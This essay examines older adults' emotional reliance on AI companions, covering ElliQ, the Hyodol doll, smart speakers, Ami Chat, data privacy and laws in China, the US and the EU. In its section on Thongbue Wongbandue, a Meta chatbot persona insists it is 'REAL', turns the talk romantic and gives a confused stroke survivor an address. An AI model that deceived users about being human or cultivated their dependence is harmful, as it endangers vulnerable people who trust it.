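In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI described emotional reliance as a pattern to detect and discourage. It distinguished healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. OpenAI reported roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% would be about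 1.2 million people.

Such an estimate depends on what people type, so it is closer to a count of people who express reliance on the chatbot than of people who actually rely on it. A user who writes that ChatGPT is the only one who understands them is easy to find, but a widower who relies on it for nightly conversation about cricket is not. The method may also count novelists and role-players who express reliance only in fiction.

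OpenAI also tested how its model responded to difficult conversations of this kind. An updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. These figures measure the quality of the replies, and users may keep relying on a chatbot even when it suggests they phone a friend.

Kirk and colleagues, working independently of the companies, gave 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 the same 100 prompts. They had another model, GPT-4.1, score the answers from 1 to 10 for how much they sought a relationship with the user. Scores rose by almost one point a year. On the trial's own scale of friendliness, where 0 was the unaltered model and 1 the friendliest, the typical 2025 model scored 0.28. Attachment in the trial peaked at 0.5 and was lower at 1, apparently because the model's warmth put people off.

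## Companion devices in older people's homes

The chatbot trials lasted about a month, and participants knew when the trials would end. Companion devices stay in older people's homes for months or years, which gives emotional reliance more time to develop. Two have reached thousands of homes: ElliQ, a tabletop robot that New York State gives to isolated older adults, and Hyodol, a talking doll that South Korean municipalities provide for older people living alone. The main evaluations measured loneliness, depression and satisfaction but not reliance, so the most direct evidence on reliance comes from a few users' comments to reporters.

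### ElliQ

ElliQ looks like a small lamp next to a touch screen. The lamp turns toward people, lights up and talks. Unlike a smart speaker, it starts conversations itself, using a camera and microphone to sense when someone is there. It reminds people to take their medication, suggests exercises, shows them pictures of faraway places and connects them to relatives by video. It also invites a little self-disclosure every day. Dena Divelbiss, a 63-year-old user, says in AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* that it asks her each morning how she slept and each evening how her day was.

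ElliQ's maker, the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, also tracks how a user's relationship with the device develops. Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) explain in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* that "trust" in ElliQ can be classified by how often, consistently and deeply a person talks to it, and on how many subjects. By this definition, a widow who tells ElliQ about her grief every evening trusts it a great deal, even if she does so only because she has nobody else to tell.

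ElliQ went on sale in 2022. In August 2026 it cost at least $40 a month plus a $250 initiation fee, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Forget Gen Z* (2026). New York's Office for the Aging gives it away through county agencies to eligible people who have Wi-Fi and speak English. By March 2026 the office had placed about 750 of its roughly 900 units, according to Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026). Washington State's Medicaid program also offers ElliQ to people who receive long-term care at home, according to OPEN MINDS's *Washington State Medicaid Community First Choice Offers ElliQ AI Smart Care Device*.

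Broadbent and colleagues, some of whom worked for Intuition Robotics, report a survey of people who had received ElliQ through 15 programs in the United States and Canada. Of the 278 users approached, 173 answered, and they had been registered for over nine months on average. About 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when ElliQ was with them, and 56% agreed that it helped them connect with other people. If everyone who didn't answer felt no benefit, the 80% would fall to about 50%. This assumption is pessimistic, but the people who answered had used ElliQ on more days than those who didn't.

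ElliQ asked the survey questions itself, and it could feel rude to tell ElliQ that it has made no difference, even for people who may be candid with a machine about their drinking or their debts. The wording also makes the answers hard to interpret, because someone who feels less lonely "when the robot is with me" may enjoy its company or may feel dreadful whenever it is switched off.

New York's Office for the Aging reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among 107 users, some of whom were also in the survey. The figure is probably the share of participants who reported feeling less lonely, which is how Intuition Robotics describes it in Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026). Someone who was still very lonely but slightly less so would count toward it. Neither the survey nor New York's evaluation had a control group. Broadbent and colleagues call for randomized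 trials.

A state-funded study at the University of Texas Medical Branch may give a more independent picture. In October 2026 it was recruiting people aged 65 or over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks. The researchers want to know what helps and what doesn't fit into people's days, which matters because some earlier users were surprised or annoyed when ElliQ prompted them several times a day.

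Active users in the New York program interact with ElliQ about 37 times a day for a total of roughly 23 minutes, according to Hoodline. That averages about 37 seconds each time, so most of these exchanges must be greetings, reminders and the like, though one could be a long talk at bedtime. About half of the use in the program's first year was for companionship, according to LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of services for older people.

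The clearest hint of emotional reliance comes from a widow named Elicati, whom Fortune (2023) interviewed ten months after her husband of 65 years died. She felt that ElliQ gave her the comfort she needed, and she wondered whether she "could have made it" through those months without it. With ElliQ there, she said, "I have somebody to talk to." But nothing in her account suggests that it displaced other people, and when she had a fall, it called her neighbor and then her daughter. It would be useful to know whether she still felt this way once the worst of her grief had passed.

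Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower, had lived with ElliQ for about four years when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that "it's like you have somebody living with you." He also said that he sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. This sounds more like sharing a home with someone talkative than being dependent on them. Neither interview covers what he or Elicati confided, or how they would cope if New York stopped paying.

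### Hyodol

Hyodol is a soft doll in the form of a seven-year-old child. It can converse using ChatGPT, and it also has scripts that Kim Ji-hee, the head of the company, based on interviews with older people. When its user comes home, it may say, "Grandma, where have you been? I waited for you all day." It says it loves its user and asks for a pat on the head or a share of a snack. Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says that Kim deliberately made the doll's character dependent on its user. Kim says many older Koreans spent their lives providing for their families and feel empty once nobody needs them.

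Hyodol also asks every day about mood, pain, meals, medication and sleep. Like CareCall's phone calls, these check-ins can alert welfare workers to a problem. According to Malay Mail, users consent beforehand to sharing the recordings. An older woman who tells the doll she has been feeling low may therefore also be telling her welfare worker, perhaps without having that in mind.

According to the company, about 14,500 dolls were in use in South Korea in June 2026. Aju Daily reported about 7,000 users in July 2023. Some dolls belong to individuals or nursing homes, and local governments supply others. *7살 손주 ‘효돌이’로 돌봄 주고받는 쌍방향 소통* (구, 2026) reports that the doll has reached 185 municipalities but counts only about 500 dolls. That count is probably a mistake, since it would mean fewer than three dolls per municipality.

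The largest evaluation followed 278 users in rural and medically underserved areas for about six months. They were 80.7 years old on average, 93% lived alone and 80% were widowed. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, compared their scores before and after, and separately examined 14 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms:

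| Measure (possible range) | All users, start | All users, follow-up | Diagnosed users, start | Diagnosed users, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, scale for older adults (0–15) | 6.69 | 5.05 | 9.32 | 8.14 |
| Depression, general scale (0–27) | 4.87 | 3.77 | 5.12 | 6.86 |
| Loneliness (20–80) | 44.0 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Taking medication as prescribed (0–20) | 11.2 | 12.2 | 11.1 | 12.2 |

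All the changes for the whole group were statistically significant, and the number of people at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. None of the changes among the 14 diagnosed users was significant. Their two depression scores moved in opposite directions, so there is little sign that the doll helps people with depression, though a group of 14 is too small to rule it out.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to Hyodol. All participants also received home care visits and had a video interview about their depressive symptoms. The first survey took place in winter and the second between July and November, when people may be more cheerful. People with very high scores also tend to score closer to average the next time, which would shrink the high-risk group even without help. The study was part of a project that Hyodol's maker supported,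 although Jung and colleagues say this did not influence their findings.

The result most relevant to disclosure concerns free chat, conversations that the user starts. Among the 21 people who started these chats most often, scores on a depression scale for older adults fell by an average of 4.74 points, compared with 1.03 points among the 22 who started them least often. Talking to the doll may have helped, or people may have become more talkative as their mood improved. The logs also record how often people started a chat but not what they said, so someone who asked for a song ten times a day could count as a heavy user without confiding anything.

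Other evidence on care robots is mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom received an AI care robot. Loneliness, social isolation and depression changed significantly more favorably in the robot group than in the control group. The review describes a separate analysis of Hyodol users, in which the reductions in loneliness and depression were not statistically significant.

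Many users treat Hyodol as a grandchild. Jung and colleagues report that these users knit clothes for it and tuck it in at night, which suggests attachment but not necessarily reliance.

Bang Chun-ja, a 78-year-old user, comes closer to emotional reliance. She went through a difficult divorce, had severe depression after back surgery, and has limited contact with her daughter. She told AFP that she prefers her Hyodol doll to people because "when I'm with Hyodol, I never get hurt." In Ma and Van Trieste's *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company*, she calls it "better than my daughter" because it is right beside her while her daughter lives far away.

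Her isolation began before she got the doll, so Hyodol probably didn't replace anyone in her life. A greater worry is that company that can never hurt her may make her less willing to risk being hurt by people. But a woman who is less depressed may also be more willing to meet people. Both could be true of her, and an interview on a single day can't show which effect is stronger.

### Smart speakers, and people who don't talk much

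Smart speakers are cheaper than companion robots, and many older people already own one. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) describes a three-month trial led by the communications researcher Valerie Jones at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. All 34 participants were over 50 and lived alone. Each received an Amazon Echo and was told to use it for at least half an hour a day, for example by greeting it, playing games, meditating or making calls.

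Participants became slightly less lonely, and the decrease was larger among those whose Echo had a screen for video calls. One man in his sixties with mild cognitive impairment used his to call a niece he hadn't seen for a long time. The larger decrease among people with screens may mean that the device helped mainly by connecting them with relatives, rather than by giving them something to confide in. But because everyone got a device, the trial can't show how much loneliness would have fallen without one.

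In an earlier pilot, a Nebraska team gave Echo Dots to 16 people over 70 who lived alone in an independent living facility. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln, participants used the devices an average of 18 times a day in the first month and 10 times a day in the second, when the novelty may have worn off. The drop doesn't suggest growing dependence in the group as a whole, though one or two people could have used the device more and more while the average fell. People who were lonelier at the start were more likely to treat the device as a person, for instance by greeting it.

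A randomized trial used a stronger design to study a different outcome, mental distress. In the trial, 112 people aged 65 or over with type 2 diabetes either received a smart speaker with a program to support healthy behavior or continued with their usual care. After 12 weeks, those with the speaker scored 1.46 points lower on a 20-point scale of mental distress, according to epocrates' *Smart speaker intervention improves mental health, diabetes control in older adults* (2026). This is good evidence that a talking device can make older people feel somewhat better, but it doesn't show that company or confiding was the reason. They may have felt better because they were managing their diabetes well.

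Many older people who have a robot hardly talk to it. *Predicting Older Adults’ Characteristics Using SARs Through Conversational Interaction* (2025) combined surveys, usage logs and conversations from 191 people aged 65 or over who had socially assistive robots, a category that includes Hyodol. Only 40.8% actively interacted with the robot.

This affects estimates of both disclosure and reliance. The conversations that researchers can analyze come mostly from people who like talking to robots, so estimates based on them will overstate how much older people disclose. If reliance occurs mainly among active users, the average rate across all 191 people would be less than half the rate among active users. It would be better to report the active users separately and to ask the other 113 why they talked so little.

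### Ami Chat and the wish for a friend that isn't human

Ami Chat is a talking chatbot for older people in Singapore. It runs on a large language model and appears on screen as a cartoon of a warm Singaporean woman who speaks in short, colloquial phrases. Its developers, led by the psychologist Yow Wei Quin at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, wanted to know what makes older people willing to use such a chatbot in daily life. They had 140 people aged 60 to 89 try it once and then fill in questionnaires.

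Participants were more willing to use Ami Chat if they felt able to operate it and expected enough help. According to 凤凰网, a standard model of how older people accept technology explained 26% of the variation in willingness. Three measures of the social side of the conversation explained another 27%: how human Ami Chat seemed, how genuine it seemed, and how much talking to it felt like a close, two-way exchange with a friend. People who found it genuine and the exchange close were more willing to use it. Those who found it more human were less willing, but only after the researchers accounted for how close the exchange felt.

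Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) leaves that condition out of both its headline and its account of the result. People who find a chatbot human will often also find it friendly, so the two ratings overlap. When a statistical model includes both ratings, the figure for human-likeness describes people who felt equally close to Ami Chat but differed in how human they found it.

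In an invented example, human-likeness correlates at 0.2 with willingness to use the chatbot, closeness correlates at 0.6 with willingness, and the two ratings correlate at 0.6 with each other. In a model with only these two ratings, the standardized coefficient for human-likeness is (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.6²), or −0.25. The coefficient is negative even though people who find the chatbot more human are more willing to use it overall. The real result suggests that seeming human adds nothing once the conversation feels close, and may put some people off, but it therefore doesn't establish that older people dislike human-like chatbots.

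All participants used the same chatbot, so the study can compare people's impressions but not chatbot designs. A man who found Ami Chat eerily human may be wary of technology in general. To test the design, the researchers could give half the participants a version that mentions a husband and children, and the other half a version that says plainly that it is a program.

People who rated their own health worse were more willing to use Ami Chat, mainly those who were dissatisfied with life or had trouble concentrating. It might help these people most, but they may also be the most likely to come to need it, and a single session can't show whether they would. *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of 32 people in which Yow's team found that the quality of the social interaction predicted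 willingness to use Ami Chat. Those people talked to it for only about 20 minutes. The team has since renamed it Ami-Go and plans to follow older people who use it at home over a longer period.

### Deception, human contact and choice

Critics of artificial companions worry that the devices deceive older people, replace human contact and create attachments that will hurt when the device breaks or the funding ends. Defenders answer that older people are entitled to choose their own company, and that many have few other options.

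The charge of deception seems weak when the user knows what the device is. Niemiec said that "you feel like a dummy at first" talking to ElliQ, which suggests he doesn't mistake it for a person. Bang presumably knows that a doll has not spent the day missing her, but she can still enjoy hearing that it has. Even so, Yow thinks older people may want chatbots that interact well, "but not chatbots that pretend to be ..."

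The charge is much more serious when the user has dementia, because she may not be able to keep in mind that the doll isn't a child. If it says it waited for her all day, she might worry about leaving it alone, and if it asks for a snack, she might try to feed it. She also can't easily weigh the risks and agree to them. Her pleasure in the doll's company would still be real, and taking the doll away could be cruel. A sensible compromise would be to keep the songs and medication reminders but drop the lines about waiting and hunger.

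People with only mild memory impairment can give their own views. The scoping review describes interviews about a companion robot with 17 older people in London and 8 outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka. Participants valued the company the robot might offer, but they also worried about privacy, shallow conversation and the robot replacing human contact. The interviews therefore support both sides of the dispute.

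The fear that companion devices will reduce human contact is partly about how families will respond. Oh Sun-hwa, the nurse who recommended Hyodol to Bang, has seen it ease depression considerably, but worries that relatives will visit less if they feel a device is looking after their parents. Surveys of users are a poor way to detect this, because parents may not know why their children visit less. However, more than half of the ElliQ users surveyed said it helped them connect with others, and Divelbiss has met new people since she got hers. Counting visits and phone calls before and after a device arrives would be more informative than surveys or individual accounts.

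The case for letting older people choose a companion device is strongest when they have no human company for it to replace. Kim Young-bun, a 79-year-old user of the Hyodol doll, told AFP that she used to have "no one to talk to all day" until her mouth felt stale from not speaking. South Korea recorded more than 3,920 lonely deaths in 2024. A doll is a poor substitute for a friend, but telling Kim so would not help her. Bang might not even want a friend, as she says that nothing is harder at her age than "being hurt by people".

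Respecting people's choices also means letting them refuse, and not everyone sees these devices as company. *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* is named after the ways older adults perceive assistive robots. If a doll asks about meals and passes the answers on, one woman could see it as a carer while her neighbor sees it as a warden. The neighbor should be able to turn off the reporting and keep talking with the doll, though a municipality that pays for it to prevent lonely deaths may not agree.

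The lack of company also results partly from what governments pay for. If a municipality buys dolls with money that could have paid for visitors, it can't fairly defend the dolls by saying that nobody visits. Visitors cost more and can't be there at three in the morning, so a doll may still be the better purchase for some people. A municipality could test this by offering older residents a weekly visitor, a doll or both, and seeing what they choose and whether they still want it six months later.

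## Attachment outside studies, and the rules that name older users

A care worker usually checks on people who receive a companion robot from a municipality, but often nobody does this for older people who talk to an ordinary chatbot on their own phones. Much of the evidence about such chatbot use comes from journalists. In August 2025, Reuters reported the death of a 76-year-old American who had set out to meet a chatbot. In June 2026, the Chinese newspaper Southern Metropolis Daily reported that the oldest AI users were the most likely to have very long chats. Lawmakers in China, New York, California and the European Union have adopted rules that cover some of these risks, but few of the rules mention older people.

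### A newspaper survey in China

张 (2026), in *与AI搭伙过日子，请AI来家吃饭！老人情感寄托风险*, reports Southern Metropolis Daily's findings on emotional attachment. Fewer people used AI at older ages, but users aged 75 to 79 and users aged 80 or over were both more likely than those aged 60 to 74 to chat for more than an hour at a time. Very old people who lived alone, had less education and knew few people also chatted with AI fairly often each week.

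The article gives no sample size for the newspaper's survey and no percentages for these findings. Southern Metropolis Daily's companion article on privacy mentions a survey of more than 200 older people and face-to-face interviews with more than 20. Both articles credit the same five organizations, most of them in Guangzhou, so they probably draw on the same survey. The organizations include an open university for older people, a crisis hotline association and a care center. If they helped find participants, the survey will have missed many people who have no contact with such places. The interviewees were supposedly all over 60, but the privacy article quotes two women aged 58.

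With about 200 respondents, the comparison between age groups probably depends on very few people. 张 quotes a rate of 42.5% for AI use among people over 75, from a report by Alibaba and Zhejiang Open University. If 50 of the respondents were 75 or over and used AI at that rate, there would be about 21 users, or roughly ten in each of the two oldest groups. One person could then change a group's percentage by about ten points.

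Even if the pattern is real, it may not mean that people grow more attached to AI as they age. Someone who takes up chatbots at 82 has usually had to overcome small print, confusing menus and perhaps bad hearing, and is likely to be unusually keen or unusually lonely. Many less interested people of that age will never have started, whereas less interested 65-year-olds might use AI now and then for recipes. Older people may also speak more slowly.

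Researchers who ran a survey in Changsha were more open about its limits. According to 华声在线's *AI养老，怎样走进普通家庭？* (2026), they approached 600 people aged 60 or over at one hospital, read the questions aloud and obtained 566 valid answers. They warned that people at a hospital can't represent the whole city. The survey asked about willingness to use AI care products, so it can't confirm the newspaper's finding about long chats. The University of Michigan's *How Older Adults Use and Think About AI* (2025) found that 12% of Americans aged 50 or over had used AI for social connection, but that can't confirm the newspaper's finding either.

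The newspaper's interviews are more informative. Hui, 68, slipped and fell in the rain and turned to an AI before calling her son. It comforted her and reminded her to get checked at a hospital. She said there were things she didn't want to bother her son with. Li, 75, asked what son would have that much patience. Others said they told AI their worries because it could comfort them.

These remarks show that some older people confide in AI things they hesitate to tell their children, but they can't show how common this is. Some of the article's most striking examples also come from outside the survey. For instance, the woman who invited an AI to dinner after telling it about her son's marriage prospects appeared in a video posted online.

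The newspaper goes further and claims that AI is widening the distance between generations. A single survey can't show that, and Hui may have been reluctant to bother her son long before she used a chatbot. Chi Yukai, a psychologist the newspaper interviewed, worries that older people could come to find their children disappointing compared with an AI that always agrees with them. But Chi also says that most older people still use AI as an advanced search engine.

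### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a former chef in New Jersey, had a stroke in 2017 and never regained the concentration he needed to cook. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighborhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

On March 25, 2025, he packed a bag to visit a friend in New York and wouldn't say who the friend was. Linda suspected a robbery scam. She took him out on an errand and hid his phone, and their daughter Julie pleaded with him. Their son called the police, who said they couldn't stop him from leaving. He set off for the train that evening, fell near a parking lot in New Brunswick and died three days later.

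The Reuters investigation *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) identified the friend as "Big sis Billie", a chatbot persona that Meta had created and offered on Facebook Messenger. The family found the chat the day after he fell and later gave Reuters the transcript, which is only about a thousand words long.

According to Horwitz's account of the transcript, Wongbandue first addressed Billie as a sister, and the chatbot turned the conversation toward romance. He told it he had had a stroke and was confused. When it declared feelings for him, he suggested waiting until they had met. He asked several times whether it was real, and it answered "I'm REAL". It gave him a street address, an apartment number and a door code.

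The chatbot proposed visiting him in New Jersey, he suggested visiting it instead, and it then encouraged him and gave him the address. This was a little less direct than the invitation to New York described in the headline.

The chat with Billie had a notice at the top that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under Billie's name, next to the blue check mark that Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

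Other parts of the story are inference. Wongbandue very probably believed that a woman was waiting for him, since he kept asking for reassurance and then traveled to see her. Julie thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. That is plausible, but he was also ignoring everyone around him. Nobody knows whether he would have remembered it if the chatbot had told him plainly that it was a computer program. He had no dementia diagnosis. The death certificate gives the cause of death as blunt force injuries of the neck. He could have fallen on any hurried walk in the dark, though he was on this one because of the chat.

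Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots claim to be real people. It said only that Billie was not the celebrity Kendall Jenner, whose likeness an earlier version had used, and did not purport to be her. Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal rules for chatbot behavior. The rules, which ran to more than 200 pages, did not restrict chatbots from telling users they were real or from proposing to meet them. After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that allowed romantic role-play with children but kept those that allowed it with adults. Four months after the death, Billie invited a Reuters reporter to a rooftop bar in Manhattan.

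The political response also focused on children. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into Meta in August 2025, and in September the Federal Trade Commission ordered Meta and six other companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

Wongbandue's case is a poor example of emotional reliance built on disclosure. The chat was short, he revealed little, and Horwitz reports no sign that he needed Billie for comfort or was distressed without it. He had a wife, two children and Thai friends he messaged at night. He was put in danger by a false belief that the chatbot encouraged, and his confusion may have made it harder to correct. Someone can act on a lie after a single evening, so a study of dependence would probably have missed him.

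Telling the chatbot about his stroke and confusion could have protected him, because it was a good reason for the flirting to stop. If he had told CareCall, the South Korean phone service, a public officer could have followed up.

### What others can do with a confidence

Older people in the Southern Metropolis Daily interviews mostly thought of privacy as protecting their money. Deng, 63, reasoned that nobody could rob her without her bank password and a verification code. Xu Yu'e, who teaches AI classes in Wuhan, tells students never to give an AI their address, identity number or bank details. She says they may talk about feelings and unhappy events, because these can't identify them.

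The rule is easy to remember and guards against the most direct kind of theft, like using a stolen password. But someone selling a fake investment or a fake romance has to persuade a person to hand over the money voluntarily, and for that they need to know about the person's feelings and circumstances, such as whether they are widowed.

The law professor Zheng Zhifeng points out in the same newspaper that an AI can also infer things users haven't told it. A question about a drug's side effects suggests a chronic illness, and a question about whether an investment is sound hints at the person's savings. Combined with what the person says about family and health, these details form a profile that companies could use for marketing and criminals for fraud. Zheng wants a ban on passing conversations with companion AI to third parties for commercial purposes.

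Experiments suggest that chatbots are more persuasive when they have even a few personal facts about the user. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either a human or the language model GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age, education and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without that information, it had no clear advantage over a human. The participants were not mainly older adults, and political debate is very different from a sales pitch, but a companion chatbot may have far more information about its user than GPT-4 had in this study.

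Chatbot conversations are already used for advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that in most countries it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads and posts they see. Its list of subjects excluded from ad targeting included health, religion and politics, but not loneliness or bereavement.

Conversations can also become public without a hack. In June 2025, Wired reported that people were posting their chats from Meta's AI app to a public feed, apparently without realizing it. In one chat, a single 66-year-old man in Iowa asked where he might find a younger woman.

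The evidence on fraud is less direct. Southern Metropolis Daily describes criminals who use AI-faked faces and voices to pose as suitors to older people living alone and gradually persuade them to transfer money. For a Reuters investigation in September 2025, journalists and the researcher Fred Heiding sent 108 older volunteers phishing emails that chatbots had helped write, and about 11% clicked a link. Neither example depended on anything the target had told a chatbot. They show that AI helps people defraud older adults and that confided details would be useful to these criminals, but not that criminals are already getting those details from chatbots.

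### What happened to China's provisions on older users

国家互联网信息办公室 (2025), China's internet regulator, published draft rules for human-like AI on December 27, 2025, and accepted comments until January 25, 2026. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026), the draft would have required companies to guide older users to name an emergency contact, and would have banned companies from offering those users imitations of their relatives. Anyone who used a service for two hours would have received a reminder.

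It was unclear whether the ban on imitating relatives covered only a user's actual relatives or every family relationship. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* gives the broader reading, describing the ban as covering services that simulate family relationships. Under the narrower reading, a widow could not have had a chatbot that spoke as her late husband, but she could have had a doll like Hyodol that played a grandchild. The broader reading would have made the doll illegal too. Some respondents to Southern Metropolis Daily's survey said they wanted an AI to keep them company like a child.

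Five government departments issued the final rules as Order No. 21 on April 10, 2026, and the rules took effect on July 15, according to a Japanese translation by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). They cover services that imitate human personality and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering and work assistants are exempt if they don't involve such interaction.

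The final version bans virtual relatives and partners for minors, according to Southern Metropolis Daily's account of Article 8. That account doesn't mention a similar ban or emergency contacts for older users. *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) and *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (Hong Kong China News Agency, 2026) don't mention them either. This suggests that the regulators dropped or weakened the draft's provisions, although short news reports can leave things out. According to 郭, the final rules encourage companies to develop companionship for older people.

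The rules that apply to all users also protect older ones. Companies may not excessively flatter users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, damage users' real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions. They also may not make replacing social contact a goal of their service. Companies must file a safety assessment for any service with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

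The rules come closer than the American ones to regulating emotional reliance itself. When a company finds that a user is becoming overly dependent, it must remind them with a pop-up or something equally noticeable that they are talking to an AI. Identifying these users is difficult. A company can easily check for two hours of continuous use, but people can use a chatbot heavily without relying on it emotionally. Geopolitechs doubted that companies could turn the draft's protections into workable procedures.

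A reminder may also do little for a person who is already dependent. The woman who calls a chatbot her best friend probably knows it's a chatbot, and reminding her doesn't give her anyone else to talk to.

### New York, California and the European Union

None of the other three laws sets out to measure dependence. They use different triggers:

| Rule | In force | What triggers a duty or ban | Are older adults named? | Does it give a checkable definition of emotional reliance? |
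|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | July 15, 2026 | Offering continuing emotional interaction; signs of overdependence | Yes, in encouraging companionship services | News accounts give no threshold |
| New York's AI companion law | November 5, 2025 | Offering an AI companion; a user's expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | No | No |
| California's SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Offering a companion chatbot that could mislead a reasonable person; knowing that a user is a minor | No | No |
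| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | February 2, 2025 | Exploiting vulnerability in a way that distorts behavior and is likely to cause significant harm | Through "age", which includes old age | No |

New York defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. ElliQ, the robot that the state gives to isolated older adults, seems to fit this definition, so the law may well cover it, although the law never mentions older people. As Horwitz notes, companions must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they aren't talking to a human. Companies must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services.

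California requires a notice that a chatbot is not human only if a reasonable person could mistake it for one. Companies must also have procedures for conversations about suicide, and from July 2027 they must report on them every year. Users injured by a violation can sue. The reminders every three hours are only for users the company knows are minors, so a confused 76-year-old man would not get them.

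The EU's ban covers AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Distorting someone's behavior counts even if the company didn't intend it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Of the four rules, only this one has a central test involving a vulnerability that can come with old age. But it prohibits a company from making an older person emotionally reliant only if the rest of the test is met, including significant harm.

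Wongbandue's chat is useful for comparing these laws, although none of the companion laws was in force when he died and he didn't live in a place they cover. He had already received the kind of notice New York requires at the start of a chat, but it scrolled out of view. His chat was about a thousand words long, so it probably would not have lasted long enough to trigger the three-hour reminder. In California, a lawyer could argue that a chatbot with a blue check mark that calls itself real would mislead a reasonable person. But if Meta persuaded a court that its small "AI" label was enough for a reasonable person, the law's notice rule would not help someone less able to notice or remember the label.

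The EU test fits his case better in some ways, since he had told the chatbot about his stroke and the harm was his death. The parties would dispute whether the chatbot exploited his vulnerability. Meta could argue that Billie flirted with everyone, including the Reuters reporter. His family could answer that a practice can exploit vulnerable people without singling them out, and that the company could easily have foreseen that some users would be confused.

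### Is it paternalistic to protect people by age?

The main objection to rules for older users is that age is a poor guide to whether someone needs protecting. China had 323 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, including many who manage businesses, look after grandchildren or teach others to use AI. Under the draft, a widow of 35 could have talked to an imitation of her husband but a widow of 65 could not, which is hard to justify if both understand that it is an imitation.

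Protection can also give relatives control that the older person never agreed to. Xinmin Weekly (2025) describes a project in which Shen Qi of Fudan University and her students placed companion robots in the homes of nearly 50 older people. Almost 40% of the adult children removed the robot's SIM card because they feared scam calls or privacy leaks, and 22% of families took the robot away and used it for something else. An emergency contact could have a similar effect. If Hui learned that her AI would tell her son about her next fall, she might not tell the AI about it.

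Defenders of rules that name older users can reply that ignoring age can also do harm. Memory problems become more common with age, and people who have them may be the least able to find a setting or ask for help. The law professor Zhang Li argues in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026) that older people and minors need a higher standard of protection, and that companies shouldn't exploit age or illness to get people to spend money or give away property. A ban on such exploitation restricts companies without limiting what older people can talk to.

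董 and 汪 (2026) criticize Chinese rules for sorting vulnerable people by a single criterion, and propose considering their mental condition as well. The rules would then cover a confused man of 58 and exempt a mentally sharp woman of 80. However, companies would have to judge their users' mental condition, probably by analyzing what they confide. Many people would find that more intrusive than a rule based on date of birth, and the companies would hold the kind of information that fraudsters want.

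Some protections don't require an age limit or a diagnosis. A rule that no chatbot may claim to be a real person would have covered Wongbandue without anyone needing to know that he was 76 or had had a stroke, and users who know they are talking to a chatbot would lose nothing. The same is true of a ban on using private conversations to sell things.

Emergency contacts are more difficult, because alerting one can save a life but can also reveal something said in confidence. The older person could choose the contact and decide beforehand what to pass on, perhaps a threat of suicide but not a quarrel or a minor fall. Xu's classes suggest that many older people could make such choices. When Xu explained that companies might use the students' conversations to train AI and showed them how to prevent it, most opted out.
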